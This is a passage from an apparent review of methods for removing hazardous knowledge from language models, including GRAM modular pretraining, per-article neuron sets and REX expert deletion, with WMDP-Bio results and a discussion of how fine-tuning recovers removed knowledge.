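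The experiment still shows a difference between models that tests of location can't, because those tests apply different edits to the same model to find out whether targeting the right weights helps. Here the same methods, used without information about where the knowledge was stored, did less damage in some models than in others. Even knowing exactly which weights store the knowledge is of limited use if the model also uses those weights for something else, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

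### Choosing the topic before training

With these methods, a developer must choose the topic before training begins. SGTM therefore cannot remove a phone number from a finished model, or a topic that nobody had considered dangerous before training. Proponents have responded to this practical objection by reserving space for many topics at once, giving every document its own space, and moving knowledge after training.

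Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module for each sensitive topic to every layer. During training, text on a topic always updates that topic's module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. They tested an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations, which would take 16 runs with data filtering.

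With complete labels, GRAM came close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers removed half the labels, GRAM performed as well on switched-off topics as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. But they removed the labels at random, as Shilov and colleagues did with Spanish. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, which have less in common with the labelled ones and may be harder to absorb. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question. Filtering may also improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes single tokens instead of whole documents, but reports that labelling errors make it less effective.

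GRAM covers only topics on the developer's list, and nobody yet knows how it interacts with the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on it, has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, treat each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source, so they don't have to choose topics. In every layer of their 1-billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are always active, and each article also activates its own random set of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons. A fact from a single article collects mostly in that article's set, where other articles interfere with it less, an effect that *Memorization Sinks* (2025) had described for repeated texts. The developer makes the model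 forget an article by no longer activating its set. Doing this made the model lose the facts found only in that article but keep the ones it shared with others, much like a model retrained without the article.

This works for a takedown request about one article, but less well for hazardous knowledge, which usually appears in many documents and so would end up in the shared neurons. The developer could instead group documents by topic, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but would then have to choose the topics in advance. Ghosal and colleagues say that handling requests that don't match a source defined before training remains an open problem.

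The main tests also left the weights unchanged and activated the neurons of the most similar source instead. Anyone with the weights and the rule for choosing neurons could therefore reactivate the article's neurons. Setting its 100 neurons to zero would prevent this, but each neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Each deletion would also remove 1.25 percent of the remaining neurons, leaving only about 28 percent after 100 deletions.

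The third reply is the most direct because it applies to finished models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts per layer and continues training with masks like SGTM's, while teaching the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes those experts and applies a light round of RMU. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio for three models with 26 to 35 billion parameters.

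| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned after the experts were deleted | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Deleting only the new experts left most of the above-chance accuracy in place, so most of the knowledge the test measures either had not moved into them or was also stored elsewhere in the model. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score, so the new experts did hold some of the biology.

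The last two rows start from the model after RMU. The fourth describes a developer who puts the experts back, fine-tunes the whole model and deletes the experts again before release. Somebody who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the fifth row is closer to what an outsider could achieve. The fine-tuning texts left out the life sciences, so they could hardly have retaught the models the answers, and much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning recovered less of it after REX than after RMU alone, where it brought accuracy back to between 71.5 and 81.0 percent.
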